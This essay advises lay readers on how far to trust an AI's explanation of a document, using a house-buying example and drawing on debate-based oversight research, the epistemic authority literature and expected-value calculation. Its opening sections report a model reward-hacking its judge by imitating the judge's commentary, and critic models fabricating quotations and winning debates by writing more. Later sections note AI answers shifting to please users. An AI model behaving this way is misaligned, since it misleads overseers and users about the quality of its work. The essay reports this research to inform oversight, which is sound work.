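Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train AI models to give answers that survive criticism. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael had a model practise debating against itself, and judges became more accurate as its debating improved. The more important test is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether debate stops a model from learning to exploit its judge's mistakes, known as reward hacking.

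Researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with a smaller model deciding how much reward each solution earned. The smaller model couldn't see the correct answers, but the researchers could, so they knew when it was fooled. When it judged solutions alone, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions first rose and then fell. The trained model had learned to add text that looked like the judge's own commentary, and 60% of the way through training it was doing so almost every time.

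In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, earning more when the judge rejected a solution. The judge kept roughly the same accuracy for much longer, and the solutions did not get worse after peaking. They peaked at 74.7% correct, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded answers that were actually right. Debate closed about 45% of that gap, but this was a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the steady accuracy more important, because on real tasks nobody would know when to stop training.

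With no limit on length, the critic won almost every debate by writing more, so the researchers capped its critiques at 150 words or fewer. Kenton and colleagues think that without such measures, debate training will by default produce models that exploit the judge. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. Letting the other side reply made up for much of the damage. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but they had not trained their critics to win.

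It was also hard to train the critic to argue persuasively for the truth. It improved only slowly when the researchers rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, although a separate test showed that it could learn to recognise correct solutions. An AI may know the right answer and still be bad at persuading a stubborn judge to accept it.

### What a private reader can copy

The simplest useful version, which doesn't require six rounds of argument between two AIs, is for the buyer to give the report and the first AI's answer to a second AI, preferably from another company, and ask whether it agrees and what the strongest objection is. The second AI should be free to agree. An AI told to attack an answer will find something to say against even a good one, so the buyer would learn nothing from the mere fact that it objected. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critics'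 disagreement was informative because they could also have agreed.

The buyer should then ask each AI to state, in no more than 100 words and with a page number, the single fact on which they disagree. The word limit makes it harder to win by writing more, and the page number gives the buyer something to check. If the disagreement is about what page 38 contains, the buyer can settle it. Otherwise, the buyer has a precise question for the engineer. It helps to write down an answer and a level of confidence before reading the exchange, because people find it hard to tell afterwards what changed their minds.

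Anyone who has to reach a verdict without an engineer could ask two other people to read the same exchange and decide separately, then go with the majority. If each of the three is right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 61% of the time. The gain is small but takes little extra effort. On the evidence so far, a long discussion before voting adds nothing.

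These steps make the buyer more likely to hear about a mistake that at least one of the AIs can detect. They don't help with facts the report leaves out, or with mistakes that both AIs make, even if the AIs come from different companies.

### Overseeing much stronger systems

Someone who supervises an AI far more capable than any expert would need more from debate than the buyer does. The supervisor might be unable to check even the last disputed step, and the debaters might have learned in training which arguments people find convincing. None of the experiments with human judges tested this situation. Carro and colleagues used a model not trained for debate, on questions that a well-informed person could have answered. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters, but the judge was a related AI model and the questions were mathematics problems with known answers. They expect persuasive but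 unsound arguments to be harder to spot on questions of value or judgement. They also point out that the previous model might oversee a newer one, which would make the gap in ability between judge and debaters closer to the one they tested.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. Until researchers have tested debate across large gaps in ability, an overseer can treat a confirmed objection as a reason to stop, but shouldn't treat a critic's failure to find one as proof that the work is safe.

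## Deciding how much to believe and whether to act

By now the house buyer may have found the right sentence on page 41, looked for tests of the AI on similar reports and asked a second AI for objections. Suppose the AI's answer is still that the house is sound, but the cracks look fresh, so the buyer still has a hunch that it isn't. The buyer has to decide how much the hunch should count against the AI's answer, and then whether to buy.

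### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) holds that the buyer's hunch should stop counting once the buyer rightly takes someone as an authority on the question. The authority's belief then replaces the buyer's own reasons for and against. Zagzebski adapted this idea, called preemption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. It applies only if the buyer has conscientiously judged that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working the question out alone.

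In *Trust and Belief*, Keren argues that ordinary trust also involves preemption. A shop owner who leaves an employee alone with the till but turns on a camera to watch does not really trust the employee, because trusting someone means refraining from taking precautions. When a person relies on what a speaker tells them, the main precaution is to weigh the other evidence. On Keren's account, then, taking someone's word for something means having a reason not to weigh that evidence.

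Raz based his argument for preemption on track records. Suppose a person forms an opinion and then gives some extra weight to an authority who makes fewer mistakes. The person will be wrong only as often as the authority in cases where the two end up agreeing, but as often as before in cases where they still disagree. Raz concluded that the person would do best to follow the authority every time.

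Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy defend the total evidence view, on which an expert's word is evidence to weigh with the rest. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, compares experts to witnesses at a trial, who advise the jurors without dictating the verdict. She asks what a patient should do if a trusted doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski had answered that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because the patient is surer that the dose is wrong than that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey replies that the patient can recognise the advice as crazy only by weighing it against everything else they know, and preemption was supposed to rule out that weighing.

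Lackey also rejects the track-record argument. A person could follow an authority every time by letting its word outweigh their own reasons, without setting those reasons aside. They would do even better, she says, by following it except when its advice is highly doubtful. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, she adds that experts may exploit the people who defer to them. Jäger objects in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that a good authority should help people see where their own reasons fit, so that they understand the subject better.

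Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends a narrow form of preemption, in which an expert's judgement replaces only the layperson's reasons from the expert's own field. Any other reasons can still count against the judgement. If the AI cites page 74 of a 60-page report, the buyer can reject the citation without knowing anything about foundations. But Grundmann denies that seeming absurd is enough reason to reject a claim. For example, if someone adds 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator, most people expect almost no gap between the rope and the ground, but the gap would be 1.9 metres all the way round. Grundmann has since defended preemption in a book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026).

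### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI systems that are reliably better than their users in some field. He thinks preemption is riskier with an AI than with a person. An AI may show no hesitation, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and users who know its record may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Lange's alternative is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

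- The question is outside the field in which someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The house buyer will often stop at the first of these. Someone may have tested a general-purpose AI on medical and legal questions but never on scanned structural reports. Lange accepts that few current systems qualify for default deference, and says narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come closest. For most AI explanations, default deference doesn't apply, and the reader has to treat the answer as evidence of uncertain weight.

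Lange presents his rule as a total evidence view, but a user who finds none of the four problems defers, much as Grundmann would recommend. Lackey makes the reverse point about Zagzebski, arguing that someone who follows an authority except when there is strong evidence against its authority is already weighing evidence. The two camps still disagree about what a belief should rest on, but in practice both need readers to recognise the exceptions, and we can calculate how good they must be at this.

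### How often overriding the AI pays

Suppose an AI is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a reader is right about 60%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| | Reader right | Reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 540 | 360 |
| AI wrong | 60 | 40 |

The AI and the reader disagree on 420 questions (42%), and the reader is right on 60 of those (14%). If the reader overrode the AI on 100 of the disagreements at random, about 14 answers would change from wrong to right and 86 from right to wrong. Accuracy would fall from 90% to about 83%, which illustrates Raz's point.

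The reader's opinion is still some evidence. When the reader and the AI agree, they are right 93% of the time (540 of 580), and when they disagree, the AI is right 86% of the time. A reader who ignored their own opinion would be 90% confident in both cases. With these numbers, Raz is right about which answer to accept, and Lackey is right that the reader's own view should affect their confidence.

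Even that adjustment depends on the buyer's hunch being independent of the AI's evidence. If the hunch comes from photographs the AI has already taken into account, adding it to the AI's answer counts the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who misjudge how much their own information overlaps with an AI's, and so combine the two badly. Lackey argued in an earlier paper, *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, that always adding an authority's reasons to one's own is not a good general policy, and neither is always replacing one's own.

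Overriding the AI improves accuracy only in cases where the reader is right more than half the time. The reader is right in 60 disagreements and wrong in 360, so a warning sign is worth acting on only if it appears at more than six times the rate when the reader is right. If a sign appeared in 30 of the 60 and only 15 of the 360, overriding the AI in those 45 cases would raise overall accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. Lackey's policy of rejecting highly doubtful advice works if the reader's doubts are that selective, but a layperson's doubts about a technical subject often won't be, as the example of the rope around the equator suggests.

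Researchers have had little success so far in combining people's answers with an AI's. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions on which GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of a few people was right 49.9% of the time. If the two sides' errors had been independent, the people would have been right and the AI wrong on about 15.5% of the questions, but this happened on only 8.9%. Choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to only 69.3%.

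In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), people and AI were more evenly matched. Of 3,957 items, groups of three people were right and Claude Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, while Claude was right and the groups wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. But the 260 set-ups the researchers tried for choosing between human and AI answers did, on average, 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the two sources. The researchers also chose tasks that are hard for AI models, so people probably have less to add on ordinary questions.

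Shi and colleagues found that people correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong when they worked without help, but 20.6% when they saw up to three of its candidate answers. The researchers did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, but the result is a good reason for readers to write down their own answer before reading the AI's.

### Facts the AI did not have

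A reader who disagrees with the AI is most likely to be right when they have information the AI lacks. Suppose the buyer noticed at a viewing that one of the crack gauges was hanging off the wall. The engineer's report does not mention this, so the AI could not have taken it into account.

Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that someone who completely trusts an adviser's judgement, but has evidence the adviser lacks, should believe what the adviser would believe with that evidence. Working this out may require guesswork with a human expert, but the buyer can describe the loose gauge to an AI and ask again. It is best to ask in a new conversation, without hinting at the answer, because an AI may change its answer just to please the user.

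The loose gauge means that the readings may be poor evidence that the house is still, but it does not show that the house is moving. Philosophers call this kind of evidence an undercutting defeater, as opposed to a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the claim is false. A buyer who confuses the two may conclude that the house is unsound, when they should only have become less sure that it is sound.

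Readers can also reasonably overrule an AI about what a document says when they have the page in front of them, or about what has happened since the engineer wrote the report. They usually know their own aims better than the AI does, such as how long they plan to stay in the house.

### From a probability to a decision

Suppose that before asking the AI, the buyer puts the probability that the house is sound at 0.70. In tests on similar houses, the AI's answer was "sound" for 85% of the sound houses and 35% of the unsound ones. These rates cover every kind of failure, including mistakes by the engineers whose reports the AI read. After the AI answers "sound", the probability is

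(0.70 × 0.85) / (0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.35) = 0.85.

Whether this is high enough depends on what the buyer stands to gain or lose. Say the house is a bargain that will leave the buyer £10,000 better off if it is sound and £90,000 worse off if it is not. If *p* is the probability that it is sound, buying is better than walking away when

10,000*p* > 90,000(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 0.90. In general, with a possible gain *G* and a possible loss *L*, the threshold is *L*/(*G* + *L*). At 0.85, buying would lose the buyer £5,000 on average, even though the house is probably sound.

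The buyer can also pay £1,000 for a new survey, then buy only if the house passes. If the survey settles the question, this is worth 0.85 × £10,000 − £1,000 = £7,500 on average, while walking away is worth nothing. The best choice at each level of confidence is:

| Probability that the house is sound | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Walk away |
| 0.10 to about 0.99 | Pay for the survey |
| Above about 0.99 | Buy without a survey |

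So when a survey is available, the buyer needs to be about 99% sure that the house is sound before skipping the survey, rather than 90%. An AI that recognised 85% of sound houses could raise the probability from 70% to 99% only if it called no more than about 2% of unsound houses "sound".

With these numbers, the AI's answer does not affect what the buyer should do. If the answer had been "unsound", the probability would have fallen to 0.35, and the survey would still have been worth £2,500 more than it cost, on average. The AI becomes useful when checking is expensive. If the survey cost £5,000, it would be worth paying for after the answer "sound" but not after "unsound", so the AI would help the buyer choose which houses to survey.

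Real surveys are sometimes wrong. If this one passed every sound house and one in ten unsound ones, paying for it would still be worth £6,150 on average. The calculation treats every pound as equally important, so a buyer who would be ruined by a £90,000 loss should demand more certainty than the calculation implies.

### Stakes and knowledge

The same probability can justify one action and not another. If the probability that the foundations are sound is 0.85, the buyer can sensibly arrange a second viewing, since a mistake would waste only an afternoon. The buyer should not sign the contract on the same evidence, because a mistake would then do more harm.

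Philosophers disagree about whether that cost also affects what a person knows. Suppose the house is sound, and better evidence has raised the probability that it is sound to 0.98. A merely curious neighbour with the same evidence might say they know the house is sound. The buyer should still pay for the survey, because a 2% chance of losing £90,000 is an average loss of £1,800, which is more than the survey's price.

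Jason Stanley and others hold that the neighbour may know the house is sound while the buyer does not, a view called pragmatic encroachment. One argument for it is that people can rely on what they know when deciding what to do. The buyer cannot rely on the house being sound when deciding whether to skip the survey, so the buyer does not know that it is sound.

Opponents reply that knowledge depends on truth and evidence, and that it would be odd if the buyer stopped knowing the foundations were sound because the price went up. They can say that the buyer knows the house is sound but has good reason to check anyway. Keren argues similarly that a person can be confident in a belief and still rationally take every precaution because the stakes are high. Both sides can agree that the buyer should get the survey, but they differ over whether someone who needs to check can already know the answer.

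### The costs of distrust and of constant deference

Distrusting an AI has risks too. In the example with 1,000 questions, a reader who ignored the AI would make 400 mistakes instead of 100. Some of these mistakes are hard to notice, since a buyer who walks away from a sound house may never find out. The fair comparison is between the AI and whatever the reader would otherwise use, which may be a guess or an expert with a six-week waiting list.

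Constantly deferring creates a different problem, mainly for experts. Lange warns that a doctor, lawyer or engineer who always follows an AI may gradually lose the skill needed to challenge it. He argues that his rule reduces this risk because users have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements, and looking for reasons to doubt an AI's diagnosis is different from making one. A surveyor would probably keep more skill by diagnosing one house in ten before reading the AI's answer, though this would take extra time.

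The house buyer has no surveying skill to lose but depends on surveyors keeping theirs. Keren describes two people who are asked to diagnose a patient and simply take each other's word for it, so neither belief rests on any evidence about the patient. Something similar could happen if surveyors deferred to an AI while its developers used surveyors' verdicts to test it. As the surveyors and the AI came to agree more often, their agreement would become weaker evidence about the condition of the houses.

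Lackey also points out that a person who defers completely to an authority ignores other evidence and misses chances to hear opposing views, so they have little else to rely on if the authority turns out to be unreliable. A buyer can reduce this risk with little effort by keeping the original report and a note of why they believed each important claim.

### A procedure for the reader

1. **Work out what depends on the answer.** Write down what you would do if the claim were true, and what you would lose if it were false. If a mistake would be cheap and easy to reverse, use the AI's answer and go no further. If it could injure someone or ruin you, **stop and ask a human expert**.
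2. **Write down what you already think.** Do this before reading the AI's explanation, and include any facts the AI may not have.
3. **Compare the explanation with the work.** Find the sentence that supports the claim and read what surrounds it. If the explanation doesn't match, discard it. If you can't get hold of the work or can't tell what the sentence means, **stop and ask its author or another expert**.
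4. **Look for evidence about the AI.** Find out how well it has done on this kind of document. If nobody has tested it on anything similar, use its answer to decide what to ask or read next, but not as your only reason for an expensive decision.
5. **Look for reasons not to defer.** Give the AI the facts it lacked, and ask a different AI for the strongest objection. If they disagree about something you can look up, look it up. If the dispute turns on technical judgement, **stop and ask a human expert**.
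6. **Decide whether an expert is worth the fee.** Estimate the probability that the claim is true, and be cautious if you have little to base it on. If you would otherwise act on the claim, multiply the probability that it is false by what you would lose. If you would otherwise do nothing, multiply the probability that it is true by what you would gain. If the result is clearly more than the fee, **stop and ask a human expert**.
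7. **Otherwise, act if the probability is above *L*/(*G* + *L*).** If it isn't, leave the house, the treatment or the investment alone.

An expert is more useful with the original work and a precise question. The buyer should choose a surveyor who gains nothing from the sale, send them all 60 pages, and ask whether nine months of readings are enough when one gauge was hanging off the wall.
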